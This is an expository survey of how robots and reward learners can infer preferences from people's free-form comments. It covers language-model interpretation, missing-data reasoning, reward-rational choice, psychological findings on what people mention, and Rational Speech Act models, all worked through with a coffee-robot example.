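Search patterns can interpret comments in a game with three colours and three shapes, but no designer could list every way people might criticise a robot. Researchers now mostly use language models to interpret comments. The grid study described earlier used GPT-4o to determine which squares a comment referred to. Some robots learn their own numerical representations of motions and comments instead of using named features.

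In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to interpret remarks from drivers who were correcting a simulated car. The driver turned the wheel and said why, for example "stay away from the cones". GPT-4o received the words, the current feature weights and how much the correction had changed each feature. In one step it marked the features the remark was about, and in another it proposed a change to each weight and gave its confidence in that change.

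The learner treats the proposed change as a noisy measurement, much as the regression treats a sentiment. If the correction leaves a feature unchanged, the formula is the same. With a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of 0.5, the weight again moves by 25/25.5 of the proposed amount. But the noise variance now depends on GPT-4o's confidence, so a vague remark moves the weight less and leaves the learner relying mostly on the physical correction. Abi Nader and colleagues also interpret the measurement differently, assuming that a remark expresses the gap between what the person wants and what the car currently aims for, so "slow down" means slower than now.

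This arrangement assumes that GPT-4o's confidence is well calibrated, which the researchers did not test directly. If GPT-4o is confident but wrong, the learner will make a large change in the wrong direction.

*Masked IRL* (2025) similarly uses a language model to mark which parts of a robot's situation an instruction concerns. When the instruction is ambiguous, the model uses a demonstration of the task to infer what the person meant.

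### How accurately they read

Language models are good at judging whether a text is positive or negative, but earlier studies reviewed in *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they have more difficulty with tasks that need nuance or structured information about sentiment. The tests are also imperfect. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) used short excerpts from film reviews, where each reference label came from the rating of the whole review. A favourable review can contain an unfavourable sentence, so a model that reads an excerpt correctly can still disagree with its label.

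The regression needs the sentiment towards each feature, which is harder to work out than the sentiment of a whole text. Liskowski and Jankowski (2026), in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs*, combined 17 public datasets with artificial examples. GPT-4o was right 82% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84%, while a much smaller model trained for the task reached 93%. Both general models are now old, and the trained model had learned the datasets' labelling conventions, which matter a great deal for borderline examples. On a well-known set of restaurant reviews, the trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than one point.

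Liskowski and Jankowski added two labels to the usual positive, negative and neutral. "Mixed" covers a feature that the writer both praises and criticises, and "unknown" covers a feature that the text doesn't mention. A reward learner should treat neutral and unknown differently. If the owner says the speed was neither good nor bad, the robot should move its estimate for speed towards zero, but if she doesn't mention speed, a literal learner should leave the estimate alone.

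In conversation, a program must first recognise that a message is feedback. A user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is making a request and also pointing out a fault in the previous answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to sort messages in real chats into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. It was right 55% of the time and found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. People agreed with one another fairly well on the same task (0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so most of the errors were the model's. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then, so stronger ones would probably do better.

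### Where they go wrong

Vague comments are a problem because they don't identify a feature. According to *From Annotation to Adaptation* (2025), even human annotators find it slow and demanding to identify a subject that a comment only implies, and they tend to agree less when the subject is abstract.

A comment is much easier to interpret alongside what the person saw and did. Abi Nader and colleagues tried six wordings of the same complaint in their driving simulator and measured the error in the learned weights. Physical corrections alone left an error of 0.51. Adding "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17, and even "Be careful" reduced it to 0.28, because GPT-4o was told which features the correction had changed. The error was much higher when the researchers withheld that information. In one real session, the program transcribed a mispronounced "cone" as "coin", but GPT-4o still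 interpreted it correctly because there was a cone on the road.

Ordinary users were less direct than the simulated ones. Fifteen people without special training drove the car with a steering wheel, and they often said things like "move to the right lane". Such a comment names an action, and the learner has to infer which features of the action made it desirable. In simulation, learning from GPT-4o's interpretation of the comments alone had worked about as well as combining it with the physical correction. With these users, the combination had a significantly lower error (p = 0.015).

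Mixed sentiment causes errors even when the subject is clear. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) examined positive French product reviews that language models had classified as negative. Between 67% and 79% of these reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "problème". The customers were satisfied overall but had mentioned one fault.

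*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that real feedback is often mixed, emotional or uncertain, so reducing it to one number can be arbitrary. Splitting a comment by feature solves part of this problem. "Nice and quick, but too close to the laptop" becomes a positive remark about speed and a negative one about closeness, both of which an average would hide. But the regression still needs a number for each remark, and "I suppose the speed was all right" could reasonably be +2 or −2.

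Politeness can make a complaint look like approval. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a small language model to judge from a user's reply whether an assistant had succeeded. An early version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full approval, with a confidence above 0.9. Its training data contained few polite complaints, so Kongsilp used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write extra examples and label the data for a later version. On two sets of real conversations that included signs of success or failure, Qwen3-32B's judgements matched those signs 81% and 85% of the time. Larger models seem to handle politeness better. In the study of product reviews, a smaller model had classified 39 negative Japanese reviews as positive, nearly all indirect or politely phrased. The large language models classified 82% to 85% of those reviews correctly.

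Interpreting a comment more accurately can't help if the reward has no feature for what the person means. If the owner says that the cup is dripping and the robot's features cover only speed and closeness, no value of f is correct. A language model that has to choose from the list may pick speed, since fast motion can cause spills, and the robot will learn to slow down even where a lid would have been enough. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections to revise the list of features, then uses demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters. This division makes sense because a person can easily name a new feature but may find it hard to put a number on its importance. Adding a feature also makes earlier comments harder to interpret, since the robot has to decide whether the owner had ignored spills until now or had seen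 none.

### What the regression leaves out

Even if a language model reads every comment perfectly, a coffee robot that takes comments literally responds to "too close to the laptop" only by lowering the weight on closeness. Its estimate of the weight on speed keeps a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, although the robot was moving fast.

To see what is missing, split the probability of a comment into two parts:

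P(f, ζ | w, ξ) = P(f | w, ξ) × P(ζ | f, w)

The first part is the probability that the person comments on these features, given her weights w and the behaviour ξ she saw. The second is the probability of the sentiment once she has chosen them. The regression uses only the second part, so it doesn't model why she chose those features.

People's weights probably affect which features they mention, so leaving out the first part can lose information about those weights. Suppose an owner who hates fast motion would mention speed 80% of the time, and an owner who is indifferent to it never would. A comment that mentions only the laptop is then five times as probable from the indifferent owner, but the literal learner ignores this evidence.

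The other learners handle unmentioned features with fixed rules that contradict each other. The pragmatic learner of Sumers and colleagues lowers their weights, so the coffee robot would infer that its owner dislikes speed. Abi Nader and colleagues keep such weights close to their current values, assuming that the person accepts that part of the behaviour. Neither rule is based on data about what people mention, and neither accounts for an owner who was watching the laptop and didn't notice the speed.

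Abi Nader and colleagues write that modelling how people produce free-form remarks "is not feasible". That may be true of the exact words, but modelling which features people mention is a much smaller task. Their driving simulator has six features, so a remark could be about only 63 combinations of them. The formula that Basu and colleagues used for feature questions already gives the probability that a person names each feature when they have to name exactly one. A person commenting freely can name several or none, and their reasons for the choice may have little to do with reward.

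## Why a person comments on one feature and not another

A full comment model would let the robot learn from the topic of a comment as well as from its content. The topic enters through P(f | w, ξ), the mention probability for short. The learner multiplies it by its earlier beliefs and by the probability of the sentiment:

P(w | f, ζ, ξ) ∝ P(w) × P(f | w, ξ) × P(ζ | f, w)

Finding the mention probability is an open problem. A solution would take any set of weights and any behaviour, and return a probability for every combination of features a person might mention, including no features at all. It would also have to match what people do on tasks that were not used to fit it. Researchers have solved only narrow cases, such as the feature questions of Basu and colleagues.

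### One comment under three assumptions

The coffee robot's owner says "too close to the laptop" after a motion that was both fast and close. Suppose the robot ignores how annoyed she sounds and uses only the fact that she mentioned closeness, so that we can see what her choice of topic reveals. It considers three possibilities for how strongly she minds closeness and speed, respectively: 3 and 0, 3 and 2, or 1 and 2. Her reward weights are the negatives of these numbers. Each possibility starts with a probability of one third.

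The robot might assume that people tend to mention whatever matters most to them. A softmax, the exponential rule that Basu and colleagues used, turns this into a probability:

P(names closeness) = e^c / (e^c + e^s)

Here c and s are the strengths for closeness and speed. Under the three candidates, the probabilities of naming closeness are 95%, 73% and 27%. Dividing each by their total gives new beliefs of 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14.

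Other assumptions about how the owner chooses her topic give different results. If her choice has nothing to do with importance, the comment is equally probable under every candidate and the beliefs don't change. If she always mentions everything she minds, a feature she doesn't mention must not matter to her, so only the candidate who doesn't mind speed remains.

| Minds closeness, minds speed | Importance guides mentions | Importance plays no part | Unmentioned means irrelevant |
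|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3, 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0 |

The difference can change what the robot does. Its average estimate of how strongly she minds speed is 1.02 if importance guides what she mentions, 1.33 if importance plays no part, and 0 if unmentioned features are irrelevant. Suppose a slow delivery lets the coffee cool, which she minds with a strength of 1.2. The robot should then slow down only if it assumes importance plays no part in what she mentions.

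### When the choice of topic can be ignored

Statisticians have a similar problem when people leave survey questions blank. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reasons for the blanks. To apply his result to comments, we can treat a comment as a form with one box for each feature. The owner has written "too close" in the box for closeness and left the box for speed blank.

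Rubin gives two conditions under which a robot using Bayesian inference can ignore the blanks. The data must be "missing at random", meaning that, given everything the robot can observe, the chance of a blank doesn't depend on what the owner would have written there. Her habits of filling in boxes must also be "distinct" from her reward weights, so that the robot would learn nothing about one from the other. When both conditions hold, the mention probability is the same for every candidate set of reward weights and cancels when the robot rescales its beliefs. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the blanks always leads to correct conclusions.

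Some comments meet these conditions. A designer could pick a feature at random and ask the owner about it. Or the owner could follow a fixed routine, such as always judging closeness first and judging speed only if closeness was fine. Whether the owner comments on speed then depends on the verdict on closeness, which the robot has already heard.

The conditions fail when people speak up about what bothers them, because not mentioning a feature is then evidence that it bothers them less. A robot that ignores this mainly loses information if it has one owner, but with many owners it can also get their average preference wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 owners mind speed with a strength of 2 and the other 80 don't mind it at all. If 80% of the first group and 5% of the second mention speed, the robot gets comments from 16 owners who dislike it and 4 who don't mind it. The average strength among those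 20 owners is 1.6, but among all 100 it is 0.4. Collecting more comments of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

People seem to treat what someone chooses to mention as informative unless they have a reason not to. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which participants predicted a student's grades from how many hours he studied. Irrelevant details about the student made their predictions less extreme, apparently because participants assumed that everything they were told mattered. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random.

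Singling out one cause can also help a listener learn. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants watched random draws from urns and tried to infer the rule that decided the outcome. Those who were also told which draw somebody had singled out as the cause got significantly closer to the rule than those who saw only the draws.

### Treating a comment as a choice

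The most general proposal for modelling feedback is the reward-rational choice of Jeon and colleagues. It needs a set C of things the person could have done, and a grounding function that links each of them to robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r̄(c)) / Σ exp(β r̄(c′))

where r̄(c) is the average reward of the motions that c stands for, β is how reliably the person picks the better option, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

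For example, pressing a robot's off switch stands for the robot's motion up to that moment followed by standing still, while not pressing it stands for the motion the robot was about to complete. The robot can therefore treat a press as a comparison in which the person preferred stopping to carrying on. The method is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and emergency stops, but not to comments.

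Jeon and colleagues include instructions, and let each one stand for all the motions consistent with it, each equally likely. Used alone, this literal interpretation can mislead a robot. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this because it compares each instruction with the others the person could have given.

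The alternatives are hard to define for free comments, because nobody can list everything an owner might have said. Jeon and colleagues restrict C to instructions that belong to the task, but the results depend on which instructions a designer counts as belonging. Suppose the owner can say "keep away from the laptop", say "slow down" or stay silent. "Keep away from the laptop" stands for the two motions that keep away, one fast and one slow. "Slow down" stands for the two slow motions, and silence stands for the motion she saw. With β set to 1, hearing "keep away from the laptop" gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

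If the designer adds "slow down and keep away from the laptop" to the list, the probabilities for the same request become 0.52, 0.27 and 0.21. This change makes sense, because the owner could have mentioned speed too and didn't. If the designer instead lists ten ways of saying "slow down" as separate options, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, even though the owner has no new meaning to choose from. Grouping comments by the features they name would avoid this second change, which is one reason to model which features a person mentions before modelling their exact words.

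Criticism is also hard to link to behaviour. "Keep away from the laptop" describes motions the robot could make, but "too close to the laptop" only describes what was wrong with one motion. It could stand for any motion that keeps away, the same motion moved to one side, or whatever motion the owner had expected. Jeon and colleagues treat punishment in the last of these ways.

Moving the same motion to one side gives a neat result. Fixing closeness leaves the owner with the cost of speed, s, while fixing speed leaves her with the cost of closeness, c. If β is 1 and she must ask for one of these repairs, the probability that she names closeness is

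e^(−s) / (e^(−s) + e^(−c)) = e^c / (e^c + e^s)

This is the softmax of importance from the robot example, so that rule is a special case of reward-rational choice. The derivation assumes that the owner comments to get a repair, that she can ask for only one, and that she expects the robot to leave everything else unchanged. These assumptions may all fail when someone is thinking aloud or venting.

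The set of options may need to include actions as well as words. The owner could have pushed the arm or switched the robot off, and Jeon and colleagues point out that choosing one kind of feedback over another is itself evidence about the reward. Making a remark while the robot carries on suggests a milder problem than switching it off would.

### What people pick out when they explain an event

In reward-rational choice, the reward is the only systematic influence on what people do, and everything else is noise. Psychologists have found several other influences by studying how people explain events. Their participants usually answer "why did this happen?" instead of "what did you think of it?", so the results apply to comments only by analogy. Still, both tasks require a speaker to pick a few things from many that are true. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* mentions an analysis that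 found about 30 causes in a story, a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car crash. People cite only a handful of them.

Whether a person comments on a feature depends partly on how far it departs from what they expected. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants two versions of the crash story. In one, the victim, Mr Jones, took an unusual route home. In the other, he took his normal route but left a little early. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only" from the point of view of his family. They tended to imagine undoing whatever was unusual in their version. When they answered from the point of view of the family of the teenager who hit him, they more often imagined undoing the teenager's actions.

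A broken rule has a similar effect to a rare event. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) gives an example in which administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from a receptionist's desk but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist runs out. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but they are less inclined to say so when professors are also allowed to take pens.

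If comments follow the same pattern, the owner will mention how the robot's behaviour differed from what she expected. She might then stop mentioning speed after a few months of fast deliveries, even if she dislikes it as much as ever. A robot that assumed her comments depended only on how much each feature mattered to her would wrongly infer that she no longer minded the speed.

An unlikely event can also make people give less credit to another cause of the same outcome. Icard and colleagues describe a game that a player wins only if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. People were less inclined to credit the coin when the dice needed a very unlikely total, although the coin's chances were the same. This is a problem for any model that gives each feature a fixed mention probability. After a near miss with the laptop, the owner might not mention speed, even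 if she would have on another day.

However, people don't always cite the unusual cause. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, showed 154 participants animations in which an expected event and an unexpected one led to an outcome. In some, two balls rolled towards two blockers, one that let most balls through and one that let few through. When the outcome required both events, 89% of participants cited the unexpected one. When either event was enough, only 32% did.

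A robot's owner who would have complained about either fault alone resembles the participants for whom either event was enough, so she may name the fault she is used to. An owner who is bothered only by the combination may name the surprising one. The effect of surprise would then depend on the owner's reward weights, which the robot is trying to learn. Researchers would have to test this with real comments, because even explanations are hard to predict. In a study of 284 people, *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found the familiar patterns, but participants' preferences among explanations deviated from the predictions in important ways.

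People also focus on what somebody could have done differently. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told participants about Mr Bianchi, who comes home late to find his wife unconscious. His lateness has four causes, including heavy traffic and a decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. Fewer chose to undo a stop forced on him by an asthma attack. The coffee robot's owner may likewise say nothing about closeness if the table is so small that every route passes the laptop. Interpreting her silence would require knowing which other routes she thinks the robot could have taken.

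What people mention also depends on what the listener already knows. Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and asked them to explain his behaviour to another person. Participants tended to cite the causes they thought the listener didn't already know about, whether those concerned George himself or the circumstances of the fight.

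This habit can lead people to mention more important features less often than less important ones. The owner surely cares more about not being scalded than about her laptop, but she is unlikely to say so because she assumes the robot's makers have thought of it. For the same reason, people explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the air. A robot that treated unmentioned features as unimportant would make its worst mistakes about the things everyone takes for granted. Researchers try to account for some of this with models of speakers who choose their words to help a listener.

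Politeness can change which feature a person comments on. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a guest who, when asked about the food, replies that it was "certainly healthy". The guest mentions health to avoid saying that the food tasted bad. A learner that treats mentioning a feature as evidence of its importance would infer that the guest cares about nutrition. The example is invented, and it doesn't show how often people are this tactful with a robot.

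### What is easy to notice and easy to say

Some features come to mind more readily than others. Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon argue that people explain things by their visible, built-in properties because these are the quickest to recall. Someone explaining their fear of spiders will probably mention the spiders' legs rather than a parent's fear of them, even though such fears run in families. Similarly, the coffee robot's owner can see how near the cup is to her laptop but not how much force the arm is using, so she may never mention force.

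The question that prompts a comment also changes what people notice. In a study by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon, people asked to describe robots mentioned many features, while people asked to explain why a robot belonged to a category mentioned fewer and concentrated on those that set it apart from other categories. So the same owner will probably comment on different things when asked "How was that?" than when asked "What was wrong with that?", and a mention model fitted to answers to one question may not fit answers to the other.

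Ease of naming is harder to study, because experimenters usually choose features that have names. Sumers and colleagues deliberately chose colours and shapes that people could describe in predictable words. Outside such games, a person may dislike something without having a word for it. A robot's owner who is bothered by its jerky movement might say "slow down", because speed is related and easier to describe. Even if the robot interpreted the words correctly, it would adjust its weight on speed instead of smoothness.

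### What shoppers tell a search tool

Recommender systems provide evidence from people who have preferences of their own and a reason to state them. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, studied tools that show a few products, let the user say what is wrong with them, and search again. They illustrate the method with a student who is looking for somewhere to live. These are four of the options:

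| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| C | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| D | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The student wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey to the university of less than 10 minutes, and the studio is the best compromise. At first she mentions only the rent, so the tool shows her A. She objects to the furniture and gets B. She asks for something within 10 minutes of the university and gets D, the closest match to B that meets this request. When she says that D is too expensive, the tool returns to B. Because it keeps no record of earlier comments, it can repeat this cycle forever without showing her the studio. A tool that adds each comment to a model of her preferences shows her the studio as soon as she mentions the journey.

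Asking direct questions can make things worse. If the tool starts by asking whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may answer "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. Viappiani and colleagues call this a means objective, a preference stated because the person believes it will get her something else. The answer would push B or D above the studio, although she has no preference about the type of housing. Viappiani and colleagues therefore prefer to let users raise topics themselves, in any order.

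Viappiani and colleagues assume that stating a preference takes effort, so a user does it only when she expects it to improve the results. She expects this only when she sees options that differ on the feature, that she might accept, and that aren't already the best matches for what she has said. A shopper who sees only notebook computers weighing about 3 kilograms has no reason to mention weight, even if she would love a lighter one. The researchers describe this account as a rule of thumb that they can't formally prove.

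To test it, they put two versions of a student housing site online. One showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. The program chose suggestions that were likely to become the best options if the user stated one more preference. The 63 active users started with similar numbers of stated preferences and went through about three rounds of comments with either version. Those who saw only matches added 0.64 preferences on average, while those who saw suggestions added 1.46 (p = 0.002).

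The users of the two versions probably wanted much the same things from a home, so the difference most likely came from what they saw. This difference is some of the clearest evidence that what people mention depends on the behaviour ξ as well as on the weights w. Even with suggestions, users finished with fewer than four stated preferences, although the site covered ten attributes.

A second experiment shows that the unstated preferences mattered. Forty students used both versions, half starting with each, then looked through all the offers to find their true favourite. In their first search, 45% of students without suggestions had found it, compared with 72% of those with suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 45% to 80%, but those figures compare the same students' first and second searches, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The students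 entered preferences by choosing attributes and values from a form, so the study can't show what people leave out because they lack the words.

Written product reviews are less useful for this purpose because researchers seldom know what the reviewers wanted. When researchers examined French reviews that language models had misread, they found that satisfied customers had often mentioned a single fault. This fits the idea that people report what differs from their expectations, but it is weak evidence about typical reviews because the researchers looked only at those the models got wrong.

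### Telling the causes apart

These influences are hard to separate because they can all produce the same comment. Suppose the owner was watching her laptop while the robot delivered the coffee, and that this adds 2 to the score for closeness in the softmax:

P(names closeness) = e^(c+2) / (e^(c+2) + e^s)

All three candidates are now likely to name closeness (99%, 95% and 73%). After hearing the comment, the robot's beliefs should be 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27, close to where they started. A robot that did not account for her attention would still reach 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, giving the owner who mostly minds speed about half the probability it should.

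More comments of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake. Someone who mentions the laptop every day may care about it a great deal or may just sit next to it. A designer could separate these explanations by moving the laptop out of the person's view while keeping the robot's path just as close to it. If the complaints stopped, at least some of them had been due to the laptop being visible. The designer could also test the effect of surprise by changing what the robot usually does, and the effect of effort by making it easier to comment.

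Researchers can also give people reward weights and see what they mention. Sumers and colleagues did this with coloured shapes, and *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) did it with flights. In the flight game, one player received hidden weights on eight features of a flight, such as the airline and the price, and described the best of three flights to a partner. The partner then tried to choose the best flight from new sets. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games. They knew the weights behind every message, so such data could be used to estimate how often people mention a feature that matters to them.

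The messages also show that a person may mention a feature to identify an option, whether or not they care about that feature. One player, for example, wrote "i like the flight that is $64". Others tried to list almost all of their preferences. Lin and colleagues argue that asking for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one suggests that the airline matters more. It doesn't show that the person likes high prices, and she might well choose a cheaper flight if everything else were equal.

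Games with assigned weights leave out much of what influences ordinary comments. The players earned points when their partners chose correctly, which gave them a reason to be informative that a person waiting for coffee lacks. They also had no real stake in the airline or the price, so annoyance, habit and tact probably had little effect on what they said. A mention model fitted to these games would need further testing on people talking about something they want.

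Once someone has such a model, it should be fairly simple to use. *MAVRL* (2026) combines several kinds of feedback by giving each its own probability formula, including one for ratings and one for when a person stops the robot, and a comment model could be added in the same way. Until such a model exists, designers can avoid part of the problem by using comments only to identify which features belong in the reward, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* does, although they could still miss a feature that nobody mentions.

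For chatbots, even the list of features is uncertain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* assumes that the qualities behind a judgement, and the weight of each, become clear only once the prompt and both answers are known. For example, accuracy may matter most in one comparison and tone in the next. If so, a model of what a person mentions on one set of prompts might not predict what the same person mentions on another.

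## Models of a person who chooses words to help the listener

Of the influences on what people mention, researchers have modelled the wish to help the listener in the most mathematical detail. If the coffee robot's owner chooses her words so that the robot will understand her, the robot can consider what she would have said if she had wanted something else.

The idea that speakers choose words to help the listener goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he observed that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree, then set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow. They say as much as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), stay relevant (Relation), and speak clearly and briefly (Manner). Listeners expect this, so they can infer what the speaker leaves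 unsaid. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, people assume she left a few, because "all" would have been more informative.

### From maxims to probabilities

The Rational Speech Acts framework (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into three equations. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build them up from a literal listener, who takes words at face value. A speaker chooses her words by imagining how this literal listener would react, and a pragmatic listener interprets the words by reasoning about the speaker:

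Literal listener: P₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(β [log P₀(w | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: P₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) × P_S(u | w)

Here u is what the speaker says and w is what she wants to convey, such as her reward weights. C(u) is the effort of saying u, and β is how reliably she picks the best words. The speaker's equation is a complete comment model, and the pragmatic listener's equation is the Bayesian update the robot already uses.

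In the standard example, a speaker uses a single word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A literal listener who hears "blue" has a 50% chance of choosing the right object. If the speaker means the circle, "circle" would raise that chance to 100%, so with β at 1 and no difference in effort she says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, and she says each half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares one half with one third and concludes that there is a 60% chance she means the square.

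The same steps work for the coffee. Suppose the owner minds only closeness, only speed, or both, and can say "too close", "too fast" or "too fast and too close". A literal listener who hears "too close" thinks it equally likely that she minds only closeness or minds both, since the words are true in either case. A pragmatic listener gives an 80% probability that she minds only closeness, because an owner who minded both would have mentioned both half the time. If the formula assigns the longer comment an effort of 1, the probability falls to 73%, so the listener's conclusion about speed depends on how much effort the listener assumes a longer comment takes.

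The listener's conclusion also depends on what they believed beforehand. Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener with good reason to expect the blue circle may still choose it after hearing "blue". Prior beliefs therefore offer some protection against treating unmentioned features as unimportant. For example, if a robot initially assigns a very high probability to people minding being scalded, that probability will stay high when an owner talks only about her laptop.

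When the literal listener starts out considering every possibility equally likely, the speaker's equation splits into three factors. The first is zero if the utterance is false, the second grows as the utterance rules out more possibilities, and the third shrinks as the utterance takes more effort. Scontras and colleagues match these to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

Real speakers break each of these rules. The factor for truth causes trouble with sarcasm, because basic RSA assigns a probability of exactly zero to any reading that conflicts with the literal meaning, as *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves. A robot using basic RSA could not understand "lovely, right next to my laptop" as a complaint. *(RSA)^2* fixes this by letting the listener reason about which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*,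 describe related extensions that handle irony, hyperbole and metaphor by having the listener reason about the speaker's goals.

People also say more than they need to, such as asking for "the big blue mug" when there is only one mug on the table. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *When redundancy is useful*, note that critics have used this habit against rational theories of language for decades. Degen and colleagues still model the speaker as rational, but they let words fit objects to a degree instead of being simply true or false, so an extra word can still help the listener. For a reward learner, a redundant mention of colour is therefore poor evidence that the person cares about colour.

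### A speaker who wants the listener to act well

The speaker's equation has no factor for Relation. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, illustrate this gap with the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. Telling her about a passing cloud could reduce her uncertainty about the world as much as telling her about an oncoming car, but only the car affects what she should do.

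They therefore gave the speaker a different goal, which is to maximise the reward the listener earns:

U(u) = Σ_a P(listener chooses a | u) × R(a)

The sum runs over the options a that the listener can choose from. Under this rule, the coffee robot's owner has no reason to mention speed if every available route is equally fast, since her remark couldn't change what the robot does. Shoppers in the housing study similarly stated more preferences when they saw options that differed.

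Under the new goal, a speaker who cares only about the listener's choice will exaggerate. Suppose a listener must choose between three objects, exactly one of them spotted, and spots are worth +1. The simulated listeners choose by a softmax with a reliability of 3. A listener who hears that spots are worth +1 picks the spotted object 91% of the time, while one who hears +2 picks it 99.5% of the time.

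In simulations, Sumers and colleagues found that such speakers told the truth only 36% of the time. Their listeners earned an average of 1.28 points on the choice in front of them, compared with 0.54 for listeners of a speaker who aimed only to inform. In other situations their average was no better (0.52 against 0.54), because they were acting on false beliefs. The speakers became more truthful when they had to consider a wider range of choices the listener might face.

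### How far ahead the speaker looks

How much a speaker should care about those other situations depends on how long the listener will act alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, made this a number, the horizon H, which counts the choices the listener will make after hearing the advice. The speaker sees only the first situation. Her utility is

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

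where U_present is the listener's expected reward in the situation she can see and U_future is the average over all the situations that might come up. With H = 1 only the present counts, and as H grows the present matters less and less.

The setting is mushroom picking. Each mushroom is worth the sum of its colour value (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern value (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). There are nine kinds, and each patch contains three of them. A guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is worth +2". A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. A description fixes the listener's belief about one feature and does not change the listener's beliefs about the others.

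Suppose the guide is at a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). To keep the arithmetic simple, the listener always takes the mushroom that looks best and breaks ties at random.

| What the guide says | Reward in this patch | Average over all patches | U if H = 1 | U if H = 2 | U if H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
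| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction is best for a single choice because it identifies the right mushroom, which no true description of one feature can do. It is nearly useless elsewhere, since two thirds of patches contain no spotted red mushroom. A guide with four choices to consider should talk about green mushrooms, even though none are in front of her. Sumers and colleagues' simulated speaker shifted in the same way, from talking about the best visible mushroom to the blue ones and then to the absent green ones.

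An owner who stands beside the coffee robot all morning will therefore tend to say "go round the back". One who is about to leave for work may say "never carry it over the cot", even if the cot is in another room. The mention probability thus depends on her weights, the motion she saw, and how much independence she thinks the robot has. A robot that assumed she could mention only features of that motion could not interpret her remark about the cot.

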